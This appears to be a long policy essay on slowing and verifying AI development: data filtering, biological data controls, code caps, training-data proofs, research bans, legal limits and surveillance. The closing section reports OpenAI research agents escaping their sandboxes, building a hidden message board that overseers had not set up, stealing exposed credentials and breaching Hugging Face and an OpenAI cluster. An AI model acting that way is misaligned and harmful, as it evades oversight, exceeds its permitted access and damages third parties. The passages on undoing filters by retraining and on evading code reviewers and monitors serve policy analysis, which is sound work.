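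Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-way multiple-choice test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did about as well as chance. The filtered models also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, while their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not noticeably suffer.

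The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens about the forbidden subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. However, the attack took only 17 hours on two chips and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily train for longer. They think good data would be harder to get, since the documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce.

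The filtered models regained much of the ability when they were given the information at the time of use. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models also did well with the abstract. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no defence worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. Filtering therefore offers little protection where the dangerous information is easy to look up, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could then also look it up without the model.

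In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training data while trying to keep biology. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical tokens inside them, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and the token filter slightly reduced scores in biology but not in other subjects.

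The factor of 7,000 is less certain than it looks because the models covered only about two orders of magnitude of compute, and it depends on extending a trend line well below the smallest of them. But the general result agrees with that of O'Brien and colleagues, and neither team found that the effect was confined to the very smallest models.

These filters can steer AI but would hardly slow its overall progress, because they remove one body of knowledge and leave the model's other abilities mostly intact. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because a model learns them from a small subset of documents. Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies such as toxic language. If reasoning and planning also come from a very wide range of text, a regulator could not remove them without removing most of what makes a model useful.

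### Controls on biological data

Filtering has a similar effect on biological models, which learn from sequences and measurements instead of ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing all viral proteins from the training data made models substantially worse at predicting viral proteins, while largely preserving their performance on other proteins. The drop was larger in larger models. But further training on the missing viral families restored the lost performance with at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 20 hours on one H100, at a cost of less than $80. The cost rises with model size and might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

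Anyone who has the data can therefore undo the filter with little compute, at least in models of this size. The same experiments also support controlling the data itself, because the models needed examples from a particular viral family to predict it well and did not readily generalize from other families.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose restricting access to biological data according to five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and would require managed access. Level 4 covers data on variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, from viral families that could cause a human pandemic. At the upper two levels, scientists would run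 their code in secure research environments instead of downloading the data, and only checked results could leave. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would have to stay there.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules, which would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts these controls with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up research by training AI systems on massive scientific datasets.

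The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. It could keep future models from gaining some abilities, but not those they can learn from existing data. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If larger models get better at this, those levels will be less effective than intended. The scheme would also fail in the long run unless every country with significant biological laboratories adopted similar rules.

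Restricting data also hinders legitimate science. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exception is sensible, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first, and early data-sharing helps with that.

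### A cap on code

To slow progress more generally, a regulator would have to limit data that many capabilities depend on. Scher suggests, as an example, that an international agreement might cap code at 5% of a model's training data. The finished model would also have to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. The purpose is to prevent models that could automate the research the agreement prohibits.

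Scher gives no experiment to support the 5% figure, and a percentage is a strange way to limit code. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens could see a trillion tokens of code, nearly twice the entire training set of O'Brien and colleagues' models. A developer could also get under the cap by adding ordinary text. Models can learn a surprising amount from little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps of it in English documents. An absolute limit on code would be harder to get around by adding text, but it would still leave open whether a model's own attempts at programming tasks during reinforcement learning count towards the total.

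To check the cap, an inspector would have to establish which data the developer used, use a classifier to label it as code or other text, and calculate what share of the tokens are code. Code is probably easier to recognise than most subjects, but small errors matter near such a low limit. If a classifier mislabelled 2% of ordinary text as code, a dataset that was really 3% code would appear to be almost 5%. Lawmakers would also need to decide how to count a programming tutorial or a mathematical proof written for a computer to check.

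Limits on synthetic data would be even harder to check. Scher suggests restricting its amount, the models that produce it or the subjects it covers, and running AI-text detectors over the training data. The detectors would have to handle AI text edited by people and human text rewritten by a model. Synthetic text can also have unexpected effects. O'Brien and colleagues used a model to write misleading biology documents, hoping to make their filtered models more ignorant, but training on them often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test.

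### Proving which data a developer used

An inspector who receives a developer's training data does not know whether the developer also used other data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the proof of training data, any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider which data produced a given set of weights. One of the paper's methods uses the fact that a model temporarily fits recent examples unusually well, which leaves evidence of the data it was just trained on.

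*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that this method cannot reliably detect added data. A model may show traces of all the declared examples and still have trained on others. This is a serious weakness if the method is used to enforce a cap, because the obvious way to cheat is to add undeclared code.

Their own system records a compact fingerprint of the model before and after every training step, together with a fingerprint of the data. It then repeats a random sample of steps to see whether the declared data really produces the recorded change. If it checks each step with probability *p*, and a check always exposes a false step, the chance of catching a developer who falsified *k* steps is

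1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of training steps are checked at random, a developer who falsifies one step has a 1% chance of being caught. That chance rises to 63% with 100 false steps, and with 1,000 she is almost certain to be caught. Random checks are therefore much better suited to enforcing a cap on a type of data than a ban on a single document. For example, to double the share of code from 5% to 10% in a run of 100,000 steps, she would have to falsify about 5,000 steps, even if she packed the extra code into as few as possible.

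Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and in their main tests it slowed training by at most 19%. Frontier training runs are far larger. The fast version also relies on a protected program running on the developer's own machines, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge or alter. That assumption is reasonable for their main purpose, making academic results easier to trust, but much less reasonable for a government with a strong motive to cheat. Records of a declared run also cannot show whether there was a second run on hidden chips.

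Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the developer's machines. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove the developer carried out every step of training on data fixed in advance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and proves that the model was trained on it. Auditors can then request calculations on the data, which could include the share of code. But Liu and Sharma cite a proof system that takes up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters, and *OVIG* (2026) describes current systems as too resource-intensive for routine use on large models.

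Developers will also be reluctant to show their data to rivals or foreign inspectors. A trusted AI system could read the data and report only whether it complied with the limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that AI systems could do this kind of confidential work in one to four years. It also warns that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy, and that people might manipulate it.

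### Copyright as a limit on data

Copyright law already restricts training data, and American courts have begun to enforce it against AI developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for training its Claude models on pirated books. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup ruled that companies may train on books they bought legally, but did not extend this to pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed.

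The settlement covers about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. If a legal copy cost $30, Anthropic could have bought one of each for $15 million, or 1% of what it agreed to pay. The ruling therefore gives developers a strong reason to buy books but hardly any reason to train on fewer of them.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the case slowed Anthropic down. The full payment would buy about 37,500 H100 chips at $40,000 each, so it could have displaced some spending on computing. But the company's models kept improving while the case was in court. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reports that the settlement sets no precedent for the rest of the industry. A ruling against training on purchased books would have restricted developers far more, because they would have had to get permission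 from each copyright holder or do without the books.

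## Proposals to restrict research and check compliance

Limits on chips and data still leave researchers free to look for better methods. In 2025, Scher and others at MIRI drafted an international agreement that would restrict this research directly. Scher describes the draft in his 2026 paper on verification and uses it as a starting point.

The agreement would ban some sensitive research and let other, "controlled" research continue under monitoring. The ban would mainly cover work likely to advance frontier AI, such as research on general-purpose capabilities, and possibly the design of better AI chips. It could also cover work that would undermine the monitoring, such as better methods of distributed training. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models but would have to stop frontier research.

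Each government would have to prohibit and prevent banned research on its own territory. The draft doesn't set penalties, though Scher thinks they could include prison. A technical body, with staff from some of the member countries, would check compliance. Scher's paper doesn't define the line between permitted and banned research, which is a serious gap. Many methods help harmless products as well as frontier models, so a researcher with a new idea needs to know whether working on it is permitted. A technical body could update its list of banned research faster than a legislature could amend a law, but this would give it a great deal of power over computer science.

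The drafters want both chip controls and research restrictions because they think neither would work alone. Better algorithms and data would weaken limits on chips, and without those limits companies could presumably keep building larger models with existing methods.

### Ways to check compliance

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations |
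| Declared organisations and their researchers | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registration of research plans |
| Known chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what people use models for |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Limits on models that can do AI research, protection of weights and algorithms |

Five of these, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher includes them because they would still make governments more confident that others were complying.

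Whistleblowers come first in his list for secret projects. Governments would set up anonymous channels, protect people who used them, and pay for good information. His model is the American Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Suppose a secret laboratory has 200 employees, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

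1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

In practice the chances would not be independent, since a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. An informant might also risk execution instead of dismissal, and there would be no corporate fine to fund a reward.

Resident auditors would work full time inside companies that had declared themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the United States since 1978. In an AI company, an auditor could attend meetings, read experiment logs and ask employees what they were working on. But she would have to follow work that changes daily, and much of it would be valuable to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them everything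 they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Both companies volunteered, so a reluctant company would probably share even less.

Automated code review would reduce the need to show secrets to people. An AI system would read all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. However, inspectors would have to ensure that the company submitted everything, and that nobody had tricked the reviewer or trained it to overlook violations. False alarms could also be a burden. If a company made 10,000 code changes a week and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to examine about 100 permitted changes every week.

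The review of large training runs has a more limited aim. Before using a monitored cluster, a developer would submit the training code, and inspectors would check it for relevant methods that were not already known when the restrictions began. A group might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it could not use that method on the world's largest clusters without showing it to an inspector. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important methods help most at large scale, so the review would be valuable even if inspectors never found the original experiment.

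A government could evade this kind of review by using the new method in a secret data centre. Inspectors would also need a record of the methods that existed at the start, including companies' secret ones. Otherwise a company could claim that it had invented a new method years earlier. Scher considers this kind of review one of the most useful mechanisms but does not report a working example.

### How much a leaky ban could slow research

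Scher estimates that between thousands and tens of millions of people could be relevant to frontier AI development, depending on whether one counts only technical staff at frontier companies or every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure. If advancing the frontier takes rare skills, inspectors could focus on a fairly small group.

He also expects most people and investors to obey the law. He informally estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but says this estimate is speculative and depends on how credible the enforcement is.

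Suppose research effort fell to 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a method improvement that used to take one year would take ten. But the remaining researchers might concentrate on the best ideas, so progress could slow by less. A simple way to represent this is to make the rate of progress proportional to the square root of effort, so that it would fall to about 32% of its previous level. The table gives the number of years until the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen a hundredfold.

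| Yearly fall without a ban | No ban | 10% of effort, proportional progress | 10% of effort, square-root progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 42 | 13 |
| 10× | 2 | 20 | 6.3 |

If inspectors could find only clusters of 1,000 chips or more, the hardwired pause described earlier would need this fall to take at least ten years. Even an imperfect ban might therefore keep such a pause workable. But this depends heavily on Scher's estimate and on who the remaining 10% are. A few amateurs would matter much less than a well-funded government laboratory that had kept its best researchers.

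### When AI systems do the research

Automated research would make several of these mechanisms less effective. Inspectors can keep track of tens of thousands of experts, but capable AI models would be harder to track because anyone who has one can copy it. If a secret laboratory used AI to cut its staff from 200 to ten, the chance of a whistleblower reporting it within a year would fall from 87% to about 10%, on the same assumptions. Scher notes that a secret project currently needs both experts and compute, but would eventually need only compute.

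Inspectors would therefore have to monitor inference as well as training. Classifiers could scan users' requests and the model's tool use and answers, and flag any that looked like restricted research. Many AI companies already run similar classifiers to detect other prohibited uses. But a user can disguise the work, for example by splitting it into innocent-looking programming tasks. Inference also needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to cover almost every relevant cluster to be confident of compliance.

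Another option is to let chips run only approved models. This would require evidence that each approved model cannot do restricted research, and current tests cannot provide it. The chips would also have to produce verifiable records of which model they were running. The closest precedent is the digital locks that film and music companies use to prevent copying, and those locks have a poor record.

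Automation would make monitoring easier in one respect, because constant surveillance of a machine raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of a person. This helps only with companies that cooperate. A hidden cluster could still run stolen or openly published weights, so Scher also wants governments to prevent the development and spread of models that can automate AI research. If such models already exist when an agreement begins, secret data centres become much more dangerous.

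Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban, and he sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Some of his verification mechanisms would need years of development before countries could use them.

### Koonin's objection

Koonin, a former US under secretary of energy, thinks verification would fail for a more basic reason. Nuclear weapons require large plants and rare materials, which governments can look for with satellites, seismic sensors and air samples. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but an intelligence agency can still watch for suspicious orders of DNA, large trials, or a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population. Koonin writes that AI development leaves no comparable signs, and that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster cannot be told apart from running a weather forecast.

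This claim is much too strong for a large training run under an agreement that allows inspections. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would need about ten weeks at full speed. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost $3.5 million. Satellite images would not show whether the chips were training a model or forecasting the weather, but the cloud company would know who was paying, and an inspector inside the data centre could ask to see the code. A run on 100,000 chips would be even harder to disguise, because few organisations use that many.

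If a government refuses to let inspectors in, Koonin's objection is much stronger, because outsiders cannot tell from electricity use alone what the chips are doing. Foreign intelligence agencies could still treat a large undeclared cluster as suspicious if the agreement required countries to declare such clusters.

Koonin is largely right about physical evidence of small experiments, and Scher agrees that many useful experiments fit on clusters too small to find reliably. A regulator would have to rely on people, documents and messages, or wait until somebody tried to use the result in a large run. Koonin gives little weight to this kind of evidence. A regulator could use it to catch some violators, but not to assure a suspicious government that there were no others.

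Koonin also warns that a company could escape domestic supervision by moving abroad, spreading out its work or publishing its models. Banks are less free to do this because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A frontier company would still need many chips wherever it went, and American export rules cover the best ones. Escape may therefore be harder than Koonin suggests, though a small research group could leave much more easily.

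Koonin would have American companies document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and share the records confidentially with a government body. This resembles one of Scher's milder mechanisms, but Koonin wants it for accountability within the United States and does not expect it to restrain the rest of the world. Internationally, he favours narrow agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons, where a ban would sacrifice little and inspectors might have something to check.

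### Limits on research compute

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project suggested four domestic measures, which they describe as tentative. None of them requires a list of forbidden ideas.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that companies were not training models or doing internal research.

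A second measure would let some research resume. Companies might have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so any advance in capability would also help their competitors. Auditors would then not have to decide whether each project in the safety share was really about safety.

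With the remaining 5%, a company with a million chips would still have 50,000 for its own research, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 23 days at full speed. It could also run hundreds of small experiments at the same time. A percentage limit therefore becomes weaker as companies buy more chips, unless the government raises the minimum shares. Lifland and colleagues would adjust these shares according to regular measurements of AI capabilities.

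An alternative to these shares is to let companies automate AI research only with older models. Companies might have to wait nine months after they finish training a model before using it to help build its successors. Finally, the government could set a maximum level of risk and let independent assessors judge whether each company stayed below it. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system in principle, but the hardest to run well. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which would add up to about 11% over a year if the risk stayed constant at that level. Much would therefore depend on the limit chosen and on the people estimating the risk.

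### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that safety work needed time to keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn.

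Under the speed limit described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and has also delayed its next pretraining run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that an agency could extend the legally required wait considerably, with narrow exceptions for safety work.

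How much this would slow research depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. Suppose the company keeps using the old model while it waits. If research goes *g* times faster with the new model, a wait of *d* days produces only as much work as *d*/*g* days with the new model, so the company loses

delay = *d* × (1 − 1/*g*)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
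|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days lost | 12 days lost | 18 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

A waiting period would thus have a modest effect while each model is only slightly better than the last, but a much larger effect if improvement became explosive. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The gain from a single new model is presumably smaller, so a 90-day wait might now delay Anthropic by a few weeks per generation. The nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggest would be much stricter.

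Inspectors would have to know which model had helped with each piece of research. They would also have to separate safety work from capability work, even though a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can serve both purposes. But they would not have to judge whether an idea was forbidden, and a company's computer logs would hold much of the evidence. The rule would not restrict people who did research without the newest model, or a group that hid its work.

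UA.News describes two ways to carry out the fifth principle, pacing the frontier. Congress could limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, or prohibit them from training or using a model above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option, with an agency setting the levels.

Some critics want much stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that some of its checks would be effective, because an unwilling company could easily manipulate its own risk reports.

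### OpenAI's capability limit

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's proposal. They call for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, even if developers align it perfectly. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each capability threshold, a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. They say the first test should be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

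OpenAI would measure capability with perplexity and other evaluations. If a model gives probability *p* to each token that actually comes next in a text, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and

perplexity = *e*^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better methods and larger training runs both reduce perplexity, so a limit on it would cover gains from either. This would avoid the main weakness of a compute threshold, which misses gains from better methods. A company could also track perplexity during training and stop before reaching the limit.

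However, different companies' figures are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total loss of 2,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their average losses per token are 2 and 2.5, so their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Regulators could avoid this particular problem by measuring loss per character on a shared, secret text.

Perplexity also misses some gains in capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system would have to compensate for its drawbacks as a limit. He explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could keep improving a model in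 that stage without changing its official score.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. The proposal also leaves the limit to agreement among laboratories, whereas Amodei wants public agencies or licensed inspectors to be able to block training. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It could be the basis for a rule, but companies or governments would still have to work out nearly all of the enforcement.

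### Limits in American law

American law probably gives Congress more room to regulate experiments than to regulate what researchers say about them. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether the First Amendment protects scientific experiments. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), it allowed the government to restrict conduct for reasons unrelated to any message the conduct expresses, even if this incidentally restricts speech. A licence requirement for training runs above a certain size would have a good chance of passing this test, because it concerns the operation of machines. A ban on describing an algorithm would be much harder to defend.

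Scher's list includes government review of controlled research before publication. This would be a prior restraint, which blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court said the government had a heavy burden to justify such restraints, and allowed newspapers to publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. A general claim that an efficient training method might one day contribute to a dangerous model would probably not meet that burden. Code review could raise a similar issue, since some courts, including an appeals panel in the Bernstein encryption case, have treated source code as speech.

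The government has more power to restrict what people publish if they have agreed to let it review their work first. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings to the agency before publication. An agency could put similar terms in contracts for government research, but most frontier researchers work for private companies.

The president also could not simply classify their work. The main executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, which usually excludes a private company's own discoveries. A special statute makes an exception for nuclear weapons designs. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, another of Scher's precedents, lets the government keep a patent application secret, but it would not cover training methods that a company protects as trade secrets, because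 the company does not file patent applications for them.

A general research ban would almost certainly need a new statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Existing export law can prevent companies from sharing controlled technology with foreign employees, but not from letting American employees develop it. Koonin reports that the administration's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary testing system and explicitly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licences. Lifland and colleagues write that the government could, with little setup time, require companies to slow down. Their claim is more convincing about practical enforcement than about legal authority.

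An international agreement would not remove these limits. The Senate would have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds majority, and Congress would probably need to pass a law to carry it out. The Constitution would still protect people from unreasonable searches and from having to incriminate themselves in an interview with inspectors.

The precedent Scher cites for international inspections also looks weaker in American law than in the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice, which countries have no right to refuse, although no country has ever requested one. The American statute implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception in an AI agreement could keep inspectors out of the military data centres that other countries most wanted to see.

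### Surveillance and repression

Some of Scher's mechanisms would give governments extensive power over researchers. High-risk researchers might have to use work computers with monitoring software, or leave their phones outside secured offices. Intelligence agencies could watch their communications, finances and contacts. Scher also considers polygraphs, even though scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. If inspectors treated a failed test as evidence of guilt, they could ruin innocent people's careers.

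Monitoring inference would affect many more people than the tens of thousands who can advance the frontier. To find hidden AI research, classifiers would have to scan ordinary users' requests about their health, work and politics. A government could start by monitoring for AI research and later add other subjects. Automated review can keep most of this material away from human readers, but only if whoever controls the classifier respects limits on its use.

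Scher acknowledges that officials could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A vague definition of restricted research would make this easier, because many people would have technically broken the rule and a prosecutor could choose whom to charge. Lifland and colleagues note that their own risk limit depends on subjective judgments, so it would be less robust under a malicious or incompetent government.

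Some mechanisms carry much less of this danger. Scher considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive, and a review of code for very large training runs would involve only a few companies. Constant monitoring of researchers' devices would be much more intrusive. But small experiments leave little physical evidence, so a government that wanted to stop all of them would have to rely mainly on watching people.

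## How laws on release and use work, and what they miss

A government that regulates only release and use doesn't need most of this surveillance. Companies advertise their products, and people who lose money or get hurt usually complain, so a regulator hears about many violations without reading experiment logs.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, argues for regulating AI applications in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He compares AI to the electric motor, which he calls a technology, and distinguishes it from applications such as the blender or electric car. Regulators can list what might go wrong with a blender, but they can do little about motors in general, because a 2-horsepower motor and a 100-horsepower motor can each run the equipment in a bioweapons laboratory. Ng considers training compute as poor a guide to danger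 as horsepower. He would impose more duties on applications with more users, and let government agencies, academics and journalists obtain information from the largest platforms. He also suspects some large companies of exaggerating the dangers to win licensing rules that would keep out open-source competitors.

Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company Meta, has taken the same position. *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (The Star, 2021) reports that he prefers regulating particular applications. He later called regulation of AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive" (PYMNTS, *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*). In an interview quoted in TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he said that industries with strict rules, such as pharmaceuticals, will have to follow them whether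 or not they use AI.

This approach also avoids Hanson's problem of defining AI. If a hospital misses a tumour, a court can ask whether the hospital was careless without deciding whether its software counts as AI, and a developer gains nothing by switching to an unusual model design. Sometimes the best rule does not mention AI. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues suggest in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that governments worried about biological weapons might achieve more by controlling laboratories and suppliers of raw materials than by controlling language models. They doubted that the models of 2023 added much to what was already in libraries. Later models may add more, but an attacker would still need a laboratory.

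Rules on use can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examine a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions such as hiring. A firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This is mainly an objection to a badly drafted bill, and Ng's tiers would spare most small firms. Their other objection is harder to answer. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users generally won't be able to detect this and may be the ones deceived.

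Ng's analogy holds only if the technology is harmless until somebody builds it into a product. He describes an AI system under test in a company's data centre as "essentially a piece of math". A motor on a test bench cannot leave the building, but AI systems now run programs while they are being tested, and in July 2026 some of them broke into another company's computer systems.

### Where existing laws draw the line

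Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research in two ways. It excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A researcher who tries a new form of attention in a few small models therefore has no duties under the Act.

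The rules for the largest general-purpose models apply earlier, during development. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before training ends. It must also assess and reduce risks from the model's development, sale and use. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, companies write a general safety framework and a report on how each model complies with it (Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Radical Optionality*).

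These duties mostly concern models bound for the European market. The Act's introductory text exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to their duties. It is therefore unclear whether the duties apply to a very capable model that never leaves its developer. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

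California's SB 53 covers internal use more explicitly. Large frontier developers must publish a safety plan that addresses catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But they don't need permission to train a model or use it internally, and they only have to publish a report on a particular model when they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also consists mainly of transparency requirements.

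SB 53 gives special protection to whistleblowers who disclose catastrophic risks, but Winter and Bullock note that it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who noticed something alarming in a training run might have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and much dangerous conduct may be legal. For example, Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model as good at finding security flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview without warning anyone.

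### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. They worked as agents, which can run programs and take other actions towards a goal, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Many had no internet access, but they could install software through an internal service, Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that needed online files it could not open. It tried and failed to get online through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking somebody to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up.

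By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not learn how significant it was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of the ability to exploit security flaws, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

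The next day the agents made a new board by writing messages in the names of folders, and they soon had internet access again. They searched Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, for ExploitGym solutions. On 10 July one agent found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July agents combined some of these credentials with previously unknown security flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours they had gone from one server process to administrator-level access across several computer clusters. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production server instances and downloaded four private code repositories.

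Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. That set off an alarm, which led OpenAI to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach the next day.

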